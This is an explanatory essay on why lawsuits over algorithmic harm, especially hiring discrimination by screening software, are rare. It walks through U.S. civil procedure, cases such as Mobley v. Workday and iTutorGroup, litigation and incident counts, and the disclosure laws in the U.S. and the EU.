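# Why lawsuits over algorithmic harm are rare, and whether liability can make AI developers more careful

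## How does a claim for algorithmic harm reach judgment?

Algorithmic harm is injury or loss to a person that an automated system's output materially contributed to. A hiring program may rank an applicant too low for an interview, a tenant-screening score may lead a landlord to turn a family away, an insurer's software may cut short a patient's care, and a chatbot may encourage a user toward suicide. The developer is the company that builds the system, and the deployer is the company that uses it on people or offers it to them. One company can be both. Most countries have no separate compensation law for these harms, so people sue under older rules about carelessness, defective products and discrimination, and judges work out how those rules apply to software.

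When such a suit succeeds, the court imposes ex post liability, a duty to pay that arises only after harm has happened. Liability is meant to compensate the victim, as far as money can, and to deter future harm. A developer that expects to pay for the injuries its product causes has a reason to prevent them, up to the point where another dollar spent on care saves less than a dollar in expected damages. Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, are explicitly meant to deter. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's information service, they punish the defendant and "serve as a warning to others".

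Under regulation, a legislature or agency sets a rule before anyone suffers harm, and a company that breaks it can face a penalty even if its product has injured nobody. New York City, for example, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Liability requires no inspectors and no prior agreement on what safe practice looks like, which helps when regulators do not yet understand a technology well. A court can apply a broad standard such as reasonable care to an injury that has occurred. But the court does nothing until someone finds out about the harm, sues and proves the case. Few people have got that far in discrimination cases over algorithms, though suits against chatbot makers multiplied in 2026.

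### Grounds for a claim

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person suing) must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused her damage as a result. The parents of a teenager who died after long conversations with a chatbot might argue that a careful developer would have tested how the model responds to suicidal users. A negligence claim is much less useful to a rejected job applicant, because courts seldom allow such claims for purely financial losses such as a missed salary.

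Product liability is a claim against those who make or sell a defective product. Some forms impose strict liability, meaning the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, present in every copy. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury at acceptable cost, a test that is close to negligence in practice. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Courts have also had to decide whether software counts as a product.

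Discrimination claims rest on statutes that cover particular fields, such as employment, housing and credit. American law recognises two main types of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional and means treating a person worse because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a practice has unequal and unjustified effects, and it requires no proof of intent. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* adds that the effects must also be avoidable. Disparate impact is often the more natural claim against an algorithm. For example, a program that never receives an applicant's age can still score older people lower if it gives weight to graduation dates, even if nobody at the developer intended this.

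### From complaint to trial

Suppose a 56-year-old payroll clerk, Carol Denby, has applied for 80 jobs at employers that all use the same vendor's software to screen applicants. She met the stated requirements for nearly all of the jobs. The rejections came within minutes or hours, some in the middle of the night, and she suspects that the software marks down older people. Her position is similar to that of Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that employers using Workday's platform rejected him more than 100 times. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

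Before Denby can sue, federal law requires her to file a charge, a formal accusation, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces job discrimination law. She has 180 days from a rejection, or 300 in states with a comparable agency, so she is usually too late if she learns about the software a year later.

Her next step is the complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit. In it she describes what the defendant did, how this harmed her and what she wants the court to order. She doesn't have to attach proof, but she must state enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face" if the judge assumes they are true. LawShelf's *Pleadings and Motions* quotes this phrase from the Supreme Court. Denby has to write the complaint with very little inside information. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title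 V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, neither side can ordinarily demand evidence until the two have met to plan the exchange, which happens after filing. She has her rejection emails, whatever researchers have published about such tools, and perhaps the stories of other applicants.

The vendor will probably respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law gives the plaintiff no claim even if every allegation is true. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes this as a legal "So what?" A claim can fail because the complaint leaves out a single allegation. In March 2026 the court in Mobley's case dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because nothing in the complaint suggested that the software could detect those conditions. In June it allowed a claim that the software identifies disabled applicants by indirect signs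 such as gaps in employment history. Plaintiffs who lose such a motion can often amend the complaint and try again. The March ruling also went against plaintiffs from outside California who had sued under that state's law, but the court let them add facts. In June it accepted that Workday could be liable to them because it allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. By then the case was three years old, and the parties were still arguing over which claims could go forward.

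In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Mahon Scoles (2026) reviewed the case law on housing discrimination by algorithms and concluded that the most significant hurdle is investigating enough before filing to survive a motion to dismiss. She considered obtaining proprietary information afterwards a smaller problem than many commentators fear.

If Denby's claims survive, discovery begins, the court process in which one side must hand evidence to the other. It covers documents, data and depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. Rule 26 allows discovery of any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the money at stake, each side's resources and access to information, and whether the expense of a request outweighs its likely benefit.

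Without being asked, each party has to disclose only the material it may use to support its own case. If the vendor has an internal test showing lower scores for older applicants, Denby must make a request broad enough to cover it. She will also want the scores, the applicants' ages and the records of how the vendor built and checked the model. Then she will need a statistician to analyse them. The statistician must file a report setting out their opinions, the data behind those opinions and their fee. The vendor can ask the judge to restrict access to trade secrets.

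Denby may want to sue for other applicants too. In a class action, one lawsuit decides the similar claims of many people, and the judge must certify the class before the case can bind them. She would have to show that there are too many applicants to join individually, that they share common questions of law or fact, that her claim is typical of theirs, and that she and her lawyers will represent them adequately. If the class seeks damages, the common questions must usually outweigh the individual ones. Federal age claims instead proceed as a collective action, which each person must opt in to and which is easier to get past the first step. In May 2025 the court in Mobley's case granted preliminary certification of the age claims, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the requirement as a "low bar". Mobley had to allege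 a unified policy, and the use of one recommendation system to score and screen applicants was enough. About 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools in the relevant period, according to court filings cited by Sellers. A court can still break up a collective later if its members' situations prove too different, for instance because employers configured the software in different ways.

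After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Under Rule 56, as printed in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the judge grants it if there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law favours the side that asked. What Denby needs at this point depends on the burden of proof, which combines two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence on an issue for a reasonable jury to find in one's favour. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury.

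A common method of proving intentional discrimination separates the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the jury. Denby first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and kept looking or hired someone outside the group. The employer must then produce a legitimate reason, such as her lack of a payroll certificate, but it doesn't have to prove that this was the real reason. Denby has to persuade the jury that the reason is a pretext. To survive summary judgment, she needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree with her. In a disparate impact case, the parties instead argue about statistics, business justification and less discriminatory alternatives.

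At trial the standard of proof is the "preponderance of the evidence", which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains as more likely than not. This is far easier to meet than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But if the jury thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that Denby lost the job because of the software, she ordinarily receives nothing, rather than 40 percent of the wages.

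### Where cases usually end

Most plaintiffs never face a jury. Cantone and Lee (2018), in *Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action*, randomly sampled 873 federal job discrimination cases filed between 2011 and 2017, excluding class actions. The cases ended as follows.

| How the case ended | Share of cases | Median months from filing |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 45% | 10.4 |
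| Voluntary dismissal by the plaintiff | 27% | 7.7 |
| Summary judgment | 14% | 17.5 |
| Early ruling, typically on a motion to dismiss | 8% | 7.8 |
| Trial | 1% | 20.8 |
| Other | 5% | 5.3 |

Defendants filed motions to dismiss in 29 percent of the sampled cases, but these motions ended far fewer cases. Some of the voluntary dismissals probably followed private settlements, so the true share of cases that settled may be higher than 45 percent.

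An older set of 1,672 cases, filed between 1988 and 2003 and charted by the legal scholar Eisenberg, had similar outcomes but more trials. Fifty-eight percent settled, compared with 70 to 80 percent of civil cases generally. Of the 522 cases that were neither dismissed nor settled early, plaintiffs lost 293 on summary judgment, and 100 went to trial. Plaintiffs won 32 of those trials, or about 2 percent of all the cases filed.

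Trials have since become rarer still. In the year to September 2025, 98 of 10,185 employment civil rights cases brought under federal law reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10* shows that the share across all federal civil cases fell from 4.3 percent in 1990 to 0.4 percent in 2025. A single category of 162,125 personal injury cases, almost none of which reached trial, lowers the 2025 figure, but without it the share is still only about 0.6 percent. For employee claims of all kinds between 2023 and 2025, the median time to trial was 1,021 days, according to LexisNexis' *Labor and Employment Federal Litigation Trends 2026* (2026).

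A suit that never reaches judgment can still give a developer a reason to be careful, because defendants usually pay something to settle and pay their lawyers either way. But a settlement doesn't produce a public ruling, and the evidence, terms and amount may all stay confidential. When they do, the next applicant and her lawyer learn little from the case.

### England and continental Europe

An English claimant would get less evidence from the other side than an American one. In the English process, called disclosure, each side must ordinarily hand over the documents it relies on and, after a reasonable search, those that damage its own case or help its opponent's. Neither side has a general right to question witnesses under oath before trial. Continental systems are usually narrower. In Germany, each side largely has to prove its case with evidence it already holds, and a judge may order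 the production of particular documents but will not permit a broad search through the opponent's files. German judges take a more active part than judges in the United States, where the lawyers largely determine how a case unfolds. The standard of proof can also be higher. English courts, much like American ones, ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, whereas a German judge must normally be convinced that it is true.

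Countries also differ in who pays the legal costs. In the United States each side generally pays its own lawyers, although discrimination statutes let a successful plaintiff recover fees from the defendant. In England and Germany the loser normally pays a large part of the winner's costs. This makes suing cheaper for someone with a strong case, but someone who cannot yet see the evidence risks paying for both sides. Both countries make exceptions for employment claims, where the rule would burden claimants most. English employment tribunals, where Denby would bring her claim, seldom order the loser to pay, and in German labour courts each side pays its own lawyers at first instance.

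## How rare are these lawsuits?

Calling lawsuits over algorithmic harm rare can mean that few harms lead to a lawsuit, that these suits are a small share of all lawsuits, or that few of them end in a judgment. All three seem to be true of discrimination claims, although nobody knows how many people algorithms have wrongly rejected. Injury claims are changing faster. Suits against chatbot makers over deaths and other injuries rose sharply in 2026, so older counts understate them.

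### What the trackers count

*Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) reports that the AI Disputes Monitor, a list of AI lawsuits kept by the consulting firm J.S. Held, contained 426 cases at the end of June 2026. Plaintiffs filed 31 of them in the first quarter of 2026 and 42 in the second, compared with 84 in all of 2025 and 62 in 2024. At that pace, they would file 146 in 2026, about 74 percent more than in 2025, although the firm says that filings are on course to more than double.

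J.S. Held compiles the list from publicly accessible sources, so it leaves out any suit those sources don't mention. About 93 percent of the cases are American, and roughly three-fifths of the American ones come from California, New York and Illinois. Intellectual property suits make up less than half of the list, although the firm says that claims by copyright owners and other content creators make up most AI litigation, which may be true of recent filings. When the list had just over 350 cases, about 69 percent had nothing to do with intellectual property. Even if every suit filed in 2026 were about copyright, intellectual property would account for only about 43 percent of the 426.

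Law students and a professor at George Washington University maintain another list, the GW Ethical Tech Initiative's Database of AI Litigation (*DAIL*). They add a case as soon as they learn of the complaint, whether or not a judge ever publishes a decision, so the database can include suits that settle early. They leave out patent disputes over AI but include some cases about statistics or data protection that may not involve AI. The database is useful for finding cases, but its size would be a poor measure of how often people sue over algorithmic harm.

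Other researchers have sorted cases by topic. Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni (2025), in *Identifying Key Issues in Artificial Intelligence Litigation*, retrieved 661 documents from the legal database Westlaw and had 347 American cases left after removing irrelevant and duplicate documents. Assunção (2025), in *Beyond Regulation*, analysed 500 court and agency decisions from 39 countries and jurisdictions, in a dataset called AI on Trial. Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, read US federal court opinions that used the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages, and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute.

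| Study | What it covers | Largest categories | Discrimination and injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghupathi and colleagues | 347 US cases | Data security 116, intellectual property 61, exaggerated claims about AI 59 | Bias 19, employment automation 33; no separate injury category |
| Assunção | 500 decisions worldwide | Legal profession 92, intellectual property 56, use by public bodies 49 | Outside the three largest categories |
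| Yu and colleagues | 559 US federal opinions | AI in legal proceedings 217, intellectual property 135, consumer protection 86 | Discrimination 22, harmful conduct 38 |

A large share of these totals does not involve people harmed by an algorithm. The 217 opinions on legal proceedings mostly concern litigants or lawyers who filed documents written by AI, sometimes with invented citations. Assunção found three cases about the legal profession in 2021, 32 in 2024, and 28 in the first months of 2025. Privacy also leads to more litigation than discrimination does. Raghupathi and colleagues put 31 cases under privacy and surveillance, in addition to the 116 about data security, and Yu and colleagues put 43 opinions under data protection.

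Excluding the opinions on legal proceedings, discrimination makes up about 6 percent of Yu and colleagues' collection and harmful conduct about 11 percent. The harmful conduct category covers more than injuries, such as a company's suit against another for using its AI service without paying. In the study of 347 cases, the categories overlap, so bias and employment automation together cover at most 52 cases, or 15 percent. Some of the employment cases concern worker surveillance rather than discrimination.

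These studies also miss cases. A search for "artificial intelligence" may miss opinions that refer only to "an algorithm" or "an automated decision system", which probably affects discrimination cases more than copyright ones. A long lawsuit can produce several opinions, and one that settles quickly may produce none. Westlaw also lacks confidential settlements and disputes resolved through arbitration, a private alternative to court. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of 168 cases in 19 countries, also drew on journalism and advocacy groups' lists to find some of the missing cases.

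### Compared with other lawsuits

Federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. J.S. Held counted 84 AI suits for 2025, about one for every 3,600 new federal suits, even though its count covers every AI topic and includes state and foreign courts.

The gap is also wide within employment law. In 2025 plaintiffs filed a record 6,796 suits alleging that an employer had failed to accommodate a disability, according to data from the legal analytics company Lex Machina reported in ABA Journal's *Employers face influx of lawsuits over disability accommodations, new report shows*. That is about 80 times the number of AI disputes of all kinds on J.S. Held's list for that year. Federal courts handle about ten thousand employment civil rights cases a year. In twenty years of records, Yu and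 colleagues found 22 opinions on discrimination involving AI, and some of those were about housing advertisements or the removal of online videos.

These comparisons probably exaggerate how rare algorithmic cases are. A rejected applicant may sue an employer without knowing that software scored her, and her case then looks like any other discrimination suit. Also, most employment discrimination suits come from people who lost a job or were mistreated in one. Rejected applicants have long sued less often than dismissed employees, partly because they seldom know who got the job instead. A fairer test would compare suits over rejection by software with suits over rejection by human recruiters, but none of these trackers separates the two.

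### Compared with harms

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public collection of cases in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford HAI, a university research institute. The share of harms that reach court must be far lower than the ratio of J.S. Held's 84 suits to these 362 incidents, which is nearly a quarter. Many of the suits are about copyright, and the incidents are mostly events that journalists happened to report.

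The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 entries and the 4,743 reports attached to them, and found that typical incidents ranged from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. Victims of deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people, often have no obvious defendant because nobody knows who made the deepfake or which tool they used. The database therefore includes some events that hurt nobody and others that were never likely to lead to a suit against a developer.

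The AI Incident Database also misses many incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that searches the news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded for all of 2025. Stanford HAI still uses the database as its main source because human editors check each entry and the records are more stable. But the editors work more slowly, and their coverage leans toward English-language media and prominent events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that relying on the press also over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies.

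The editors' choices also affect what the database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026. Twenty-seven concerned scams and impersonation, 11 concerned chatbots and risks such as self-harm or violence, and only five concerned employment, pricing and similar economic harms. Atherton warns against treating such groups as measures of how often incidents occur. For example, a cluster of incidents from Kosovo appeared because Atherton chose to search the country's local press. Some entries concern events from years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in 2021.

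A single incident can also have many victims. One of the new entries covers more than 8,000 people whom the messaging service Discord reportedly banned by mistake after its automated moderation flagged harmless images.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. For illustration, if each filter let through half the harms that reached it, the database would contain one harm in 64. Nobody has measured the real rates, which must vary by type of harm. According to the framework, acute, dramatic injuries that involve consumers and are clearly due to AI have the best chance of being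 recorded. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot fits that description much better than an unexplained rejection email.

Even so, discrimination takes up a larger share of recorded incidents than of court opinions. Yu and colleagues compared their collection of opinions with the AI Incident Database as of March 2026. About 15 percent of the incidents involved discrimination, misrepresentation of social groups or unequal performance across them. The share was 4 percent for the opinions, or 6 percent excluding those on legal proceedings. This suggests that discrimination leads to litigation less often than other reported harms do. But the comparison is rough, because the incidents come from around the world and the opinions only from American federal courts.

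The number of people exposed to these systems is another way to gauge what may be missing. If only one in a million of the 1.1 billion rejections at issue in Derek Mobley's suit against Workday were unlawful, that would be 1,100 unlawful rejections, more than twice the number of cases on J.S. Held's list. But many of the people affected could join Mobley's collective action, and a tracker would still count it as one case. So the number of suits can stay low even when a single suit involves a lot of money.

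### Cases that end in a judgment

Most AI litigation has not reached a final judgment. Many of the disputes examined in Cen, Ismael and Zheng's *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) ended before trial, often in a settlement. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* reports that the parties in one of the leading wrongful death cases against a generative AI company have told the court they have agreed to settle.

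Few American civil cases reach trial, and those that do take years. At the median pace for employee claims, a suit filed in March 2026, such as the wrongful death claim against Google over its Gemini chatbot, would reach a jury around December 2028. The lack of verdicts against chatbot makers so far is therefore very weak evidence about whether the claims have merit.

A low trial rate is a bigger problem, however, when there are few suits. Ordinary employment discrimination law still produces about a hundred federal trials a year because there are so many cases. If plaintiffs bring a few dozen suits a year over discriminatory algorithms and 1 percent go to trial, most years will have no trial. Lawyers then have no verdicts to help them estimate what a claim is worth.

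### How often people claim for other injuries

Medicine is a useful baseline because researchers can look for negligent injuries in hospital records without waiting for patients to complain. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) estimated that medical care caused 98,609 injuries among the 2.7 million patients discharged from New York hospitals in 1984, and that negligence contributed to 27,179 of them.

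In *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (1991), Localio, Lawthers and colleagues then matched the records of 31,429 randomly chosen patients with malpractice claims. Across the state there were 3,570 claims, or one for every 7.6 negligent injuries. They point out that this ratio overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most of the claims in their sample did not arise from an injury that the reviewers blamed on negligence. When they followed individual patients, they found that only 1.53 percent of negligent injuries, about one in 65, had led to a claim. The sample contained 47 claims, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but it was clearly far below the 13 percent that the statewide ratio implies.

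Household surveys show a similar reluctance to claim. In a national survey of accident victims, published by the research organisation RAND in 1991, Hensler and colleagues found that most sought no compensation from whoever might have been responsible, and few sued. Around 1980, Miller and Sarat surveyed American households about a wider range of grievances. They found that people who thought they had suffered discrimination were much less likely to take it up with the party responsible than people with complaints about faulty goods or unpaid debts.

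A low rate of claims is normal, especially for discrimination. Patients know which hospital treated them, but they still filed claims for very few negligent injuries. Job applicants may not know that software scored them, so it would be surprising if they claimed more often. The shortage of judgments is also mostly not specific to algorithmic harm, since nearly all civil cases end without one.

The small number of discrimination suits does seem particular to algorithms, given that plaintiffs bring thousands of ordinary ones every year and a single vendor's software can reject applicants at thousands of employers. Poor labelling and the general scarcity of suits over hiring explain some of this gap, but the available counts can't show how much. The newness of the technology doesn't convincingly explain the rest. Employers were using software to sort applicants long before chatbots became popular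 in late 2022, yet people injured by chatbots took less than four years to establish a growing line of cases.

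## Why do many people harmed by an algorithm never find out?

People sue only after they come to believe that someone wronged them. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps that lead to a dispute. Naming is recognising that an experience was harmful. Blaming is believing that the harm was somebody's fault and that something could be done about it. Claiming is asking for a remedy from the person or company responsible. If the other side refuses, there is a dispute, which may go to court.

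Felstiner and colleagues give the example of asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They named the injury when they began to see this as a problem, and they blamed someone when they held their employer or the manufacturer responsible. According to the researchers, most injuries that never lead to a dispute are never named or never blamed on anyone, and naming may be the more important of these steps. Naming is also hard to study, because asking workers about their symptoms may change what they notice.

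Carol Denby, the payroll clerk with 80 rejections, knows she didn't get the jobs, but she can't easily tell whether anyone is to blame. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected, and a rejection email looks the same whether or not the decision was lawful. Many applicants don't know that software scored them. Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that even those who suspect it can't see which program handled the intake, which read the résumé and which produced the final score.

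Denby also sees only her own results. Suppose a program advances 30 percent of younger applicants but only 24 percent of equally qualified older ones, and that every older applicant it advances would also have advanced if they were younger. Out of 100 older applicants, it rejects 76. It would have rejected 70 of them at any age, and it rejected the other six because they were older. If Denby is one of the 76, there is about an 8 percent chance that her age made the difference. Even if she knew the program was biased, she couldn't tell from the email whether she was one of the six.

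To make a claim, she then needs to know who to bring it against. The employer's name is on the job advertisement, but the vendor's may not be. American employers generally don't have to explain a rejection, and a reply that other candidates were a better fit would give her nothing to dispute. The deadline for her to file a charge is also approaching.

Other victims don't know they missed anything. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054 to settle a US Justice Department case over algorithms that allegedly used traits such as race and sex in choosing who saw housing advertisements. Someone who never sees an advertisement for a flat doesn't receive a rejection that might make them suspect discrimination.

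### The injuries that courts see

Kim (2026), in *Incognito Consumer Harm*, argues that American consumer protection is generally weak against wrongdoing that companies design so that most victims won't notice it. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that secretly records video inside people's homes and a dating app whose operator keeps photo IDs it promised to delete. Victims who don't notice the harm don't report it to regulators or hire lawyers, so its discovery depends largely on leaks, hacks, whistleblowers and luck.

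Kim and Eisler describe the result as survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that survived some selection process. Lawyers and legislators learn about harm mainly from injuries that were visible enough to litigate, and they may mistake these for all the harm that occurs. A class action doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to discover the injury before a lawyer can sue on behalf of everyone else.

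Kim also criticises scholars who describe invisible harms and then propose bans, larger damages or procedural reforms, all of which help only after someone has detected the harm. Felstiner and colleagues had a similar worry about efforts to improve access to justice. Small claims courts and waived court fees help people who already have a dispute, so if poorer and less educated people are less likely to recognise an injury, these reforms could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

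Hiring software doesn't fit Kim's definition perfectly. A vendor may not know that its scores disadvantage older people, especially if it has never checked, so the harm can be hidden without anyone intending to hide it. But survivorship bias doesn't depend on intent, so the argument about what courts see still applies.

A bigger limitation is that we can't use this argument to estimate how much harm is hidden. Researchers in the malpractice studies found unclaimed injuries by reading hospital records, but the equivalent records for hiring belong to employers and vendors. Without those records, a small number of lawsuits is consistent with either widespread discrimination or very little. Kim and Eisler, who think existing discrimination law is well suited to algorithms, go further and call the failure to detect discrimination the dominant constraint on these cases. That is plausible, but they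 don't compare it with the other obstacles.

Derek Mobley had reason to suspect software because many of his rejections arrived outside business hours, and one came less than an hour after he applied. A vendor could remove this clue by delaying every rejection for three working days, without changing any of the decisions.

### How an applicant caught iTutorGroup

An applicant to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, found much stronger evidence. According to HR Dive, she applied with her real birth date and the company immediately rejected her. About a day later she applied again with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview.

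The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that more than 200 applicants had been rejected as a result. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called the case the agency's first over AI discrimination in hiring. The company denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, which is less than $1,825 per applicant. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a collection of court records, iTutorGroup had by then stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it starts again, the settlement bars it from asking for a birth date before making a job offer.

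The alleged rule was about as easy to detect as a discriminatory rule can be. It used one piece of information, which the applicant had typed in herself and could change. Because the rule applied to everyone above the cutoff, however well qualified, changing that one answer was enough to reverse the outcome. Only one of the victims had to discover the rule. If each of 200 people independently had a 1 percent chance of discovering it, the chance that at least one would was about 87 percent.

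A learned score is much harder to test in this way. A program produces it by working out from past data how much weight to give each feature of an application. The hiring software company Eightfold AI, for example, produces a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), filed by two job applicants, uses the company's publications to describe how the software works. The software first uses a language model to compare the applicant's skills and past jobs with the vacancy. It then calculates features such as how well her seniority fits and how closely she resembles people who have done the job well. Finally, it combines these features into a prediction, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

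If such a score disadvantaged older people, Denby might find no age field to change, only indirect signs of age such as graduation dates, years in senior posts or a list of outdated software. To test the score, she would have to invent a younger person's career, and an employer that discovered this could reject her for lying. She also wouldn't see the score. A rise from 3.0 to 3.5 might still leave her below the cutoff where recruiters stop reading, and that cutoff could move with the strength of the other applicants.

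Even an exact repeat of the iTutorGroup experiment would usually fail. At the 8 percent rate above, if 200 rejected older applicants each tried it once, only about 16 would get a different result. Each of those 16 could easily attribute it to luck, and nobody would see all 200 results together.

### Notices under credit-reporting law

Several laws address this problem by requiring companies to tell people about automated decisions. American lenders, for instance, must give rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision or tell them how to get them. No general rule of this kind covers hiring, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies when an employer gets a "consumer report" on a job applicant from an outside agency, such as a background-check company.

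The employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it intends to request a report, and must get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights, so that she can dispute any errors. She can also ask the agency what information it holds on her and where it came from.

In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, arguing that its scores are consumer reports and that it ignored these rules. Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for several jobs at PayPal, which uses Eightfold's software, and did not get an interview. The application page's web address contained Eightfold's name, but Kistler and Bhaumik say that many applicants may not know the company exists. They can win without proving discrimination. Federal law allows damages of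 $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and a similar California law allows at least $10,000.

Eightfold says it is a software company rather than a consumer reporting agency and doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). It also told HR Brew (2026) that candidates can view their data and correct errors. Federal guidance from 2024 favoured the applicants' reading of the law. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) notes that the withdrawal didn't change the statute. The judge heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled by late summer.

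If the applicants' theory succeeds, someone in Denby's position should learn that a report exists, who produced it and what it contains. A company that failed to send the notices could be sued for that failure alone. To bring a discrimination claim, an applicant would still need other people's scores. Several hundred applicants could pool their reports and compare scores with ages, although those who volunteered might not be typical.

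Claims about errors have had mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement over a coding error that allegedly changed people's credit scores for about three weeks in 2022, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Orrick's *Eighth Circuit affirms consumer reporting agency's reliance on court website* (2026) describes a man whose background checks twice included his twin brother's speeding ticket. He knew what was wrong and who had reported it, but he lost because the agency had followed "reasonable procedures" by searching a state court website for his full name and date of birth. A learned score can disadvantage older people even when every fact it uses is accurate, which leaves an applicant with nothing to correct.

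Some states now require notices whether or not a consumer report is involved. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in hiring and certain other decisions. The state proposed rules requiring employers to name the product and its developer, but withdrew the proposal in June. From October 2027, Connecticut will require some employers to disclose a tool's trade name and the kinds of personal data it analyses. Denby could then identify the vendor, but she still wouldn't learn how other applicants had fared.

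### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, provides some information about groups. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish the results of an annual bias audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. If an audit showed that a tool selected Black applicants at 60 percent of the rate for white applicants, a rejected Black applicant would have useful evidence for a disparate impact claim. However, an audit can combine data from several employers, so the figure may not be accurate for the employer that rejected her. The law doesn't require a comparison by age, so it would help Denby find out that an employer used software but wouldn't help her prove her case.

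The law also depends on employers admitting that it applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and an employer can decide that its recruiters have enough discretion for its tool to be exempt. An applicant who receives no notice can't easily tell whether the employer broke the law, used an exempt tool or used no tool at all, so she is unlikely to complain.

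In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. Mills reports that since January 2026 the city has investigated employers on its own initiative and issued its first real fines, but doesn't say how many or how large. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day. Proactive inspections suit the problem better than waiting for complaints, because they don't require an applicant to realize that a notice is missing.

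### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that companies make about them solely by automated means. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit inadequate.

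The court held that the company must explain, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data it had used and how they led to the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the outcome would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

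This nearly gives people a right to the experiment that the iTutorGroup applicant ran herself. If Denby had applied for a job in Vienna, she could ask how a later graduation date would have affected her score. If the answer showed that she would have got an interview, it could support a claim of age discrimination. But she would depend on the company to do the calculation honestly and to choose relevant changes. The right also covers only her own data, so it wouldn't show whether older applicants as a group did worse.

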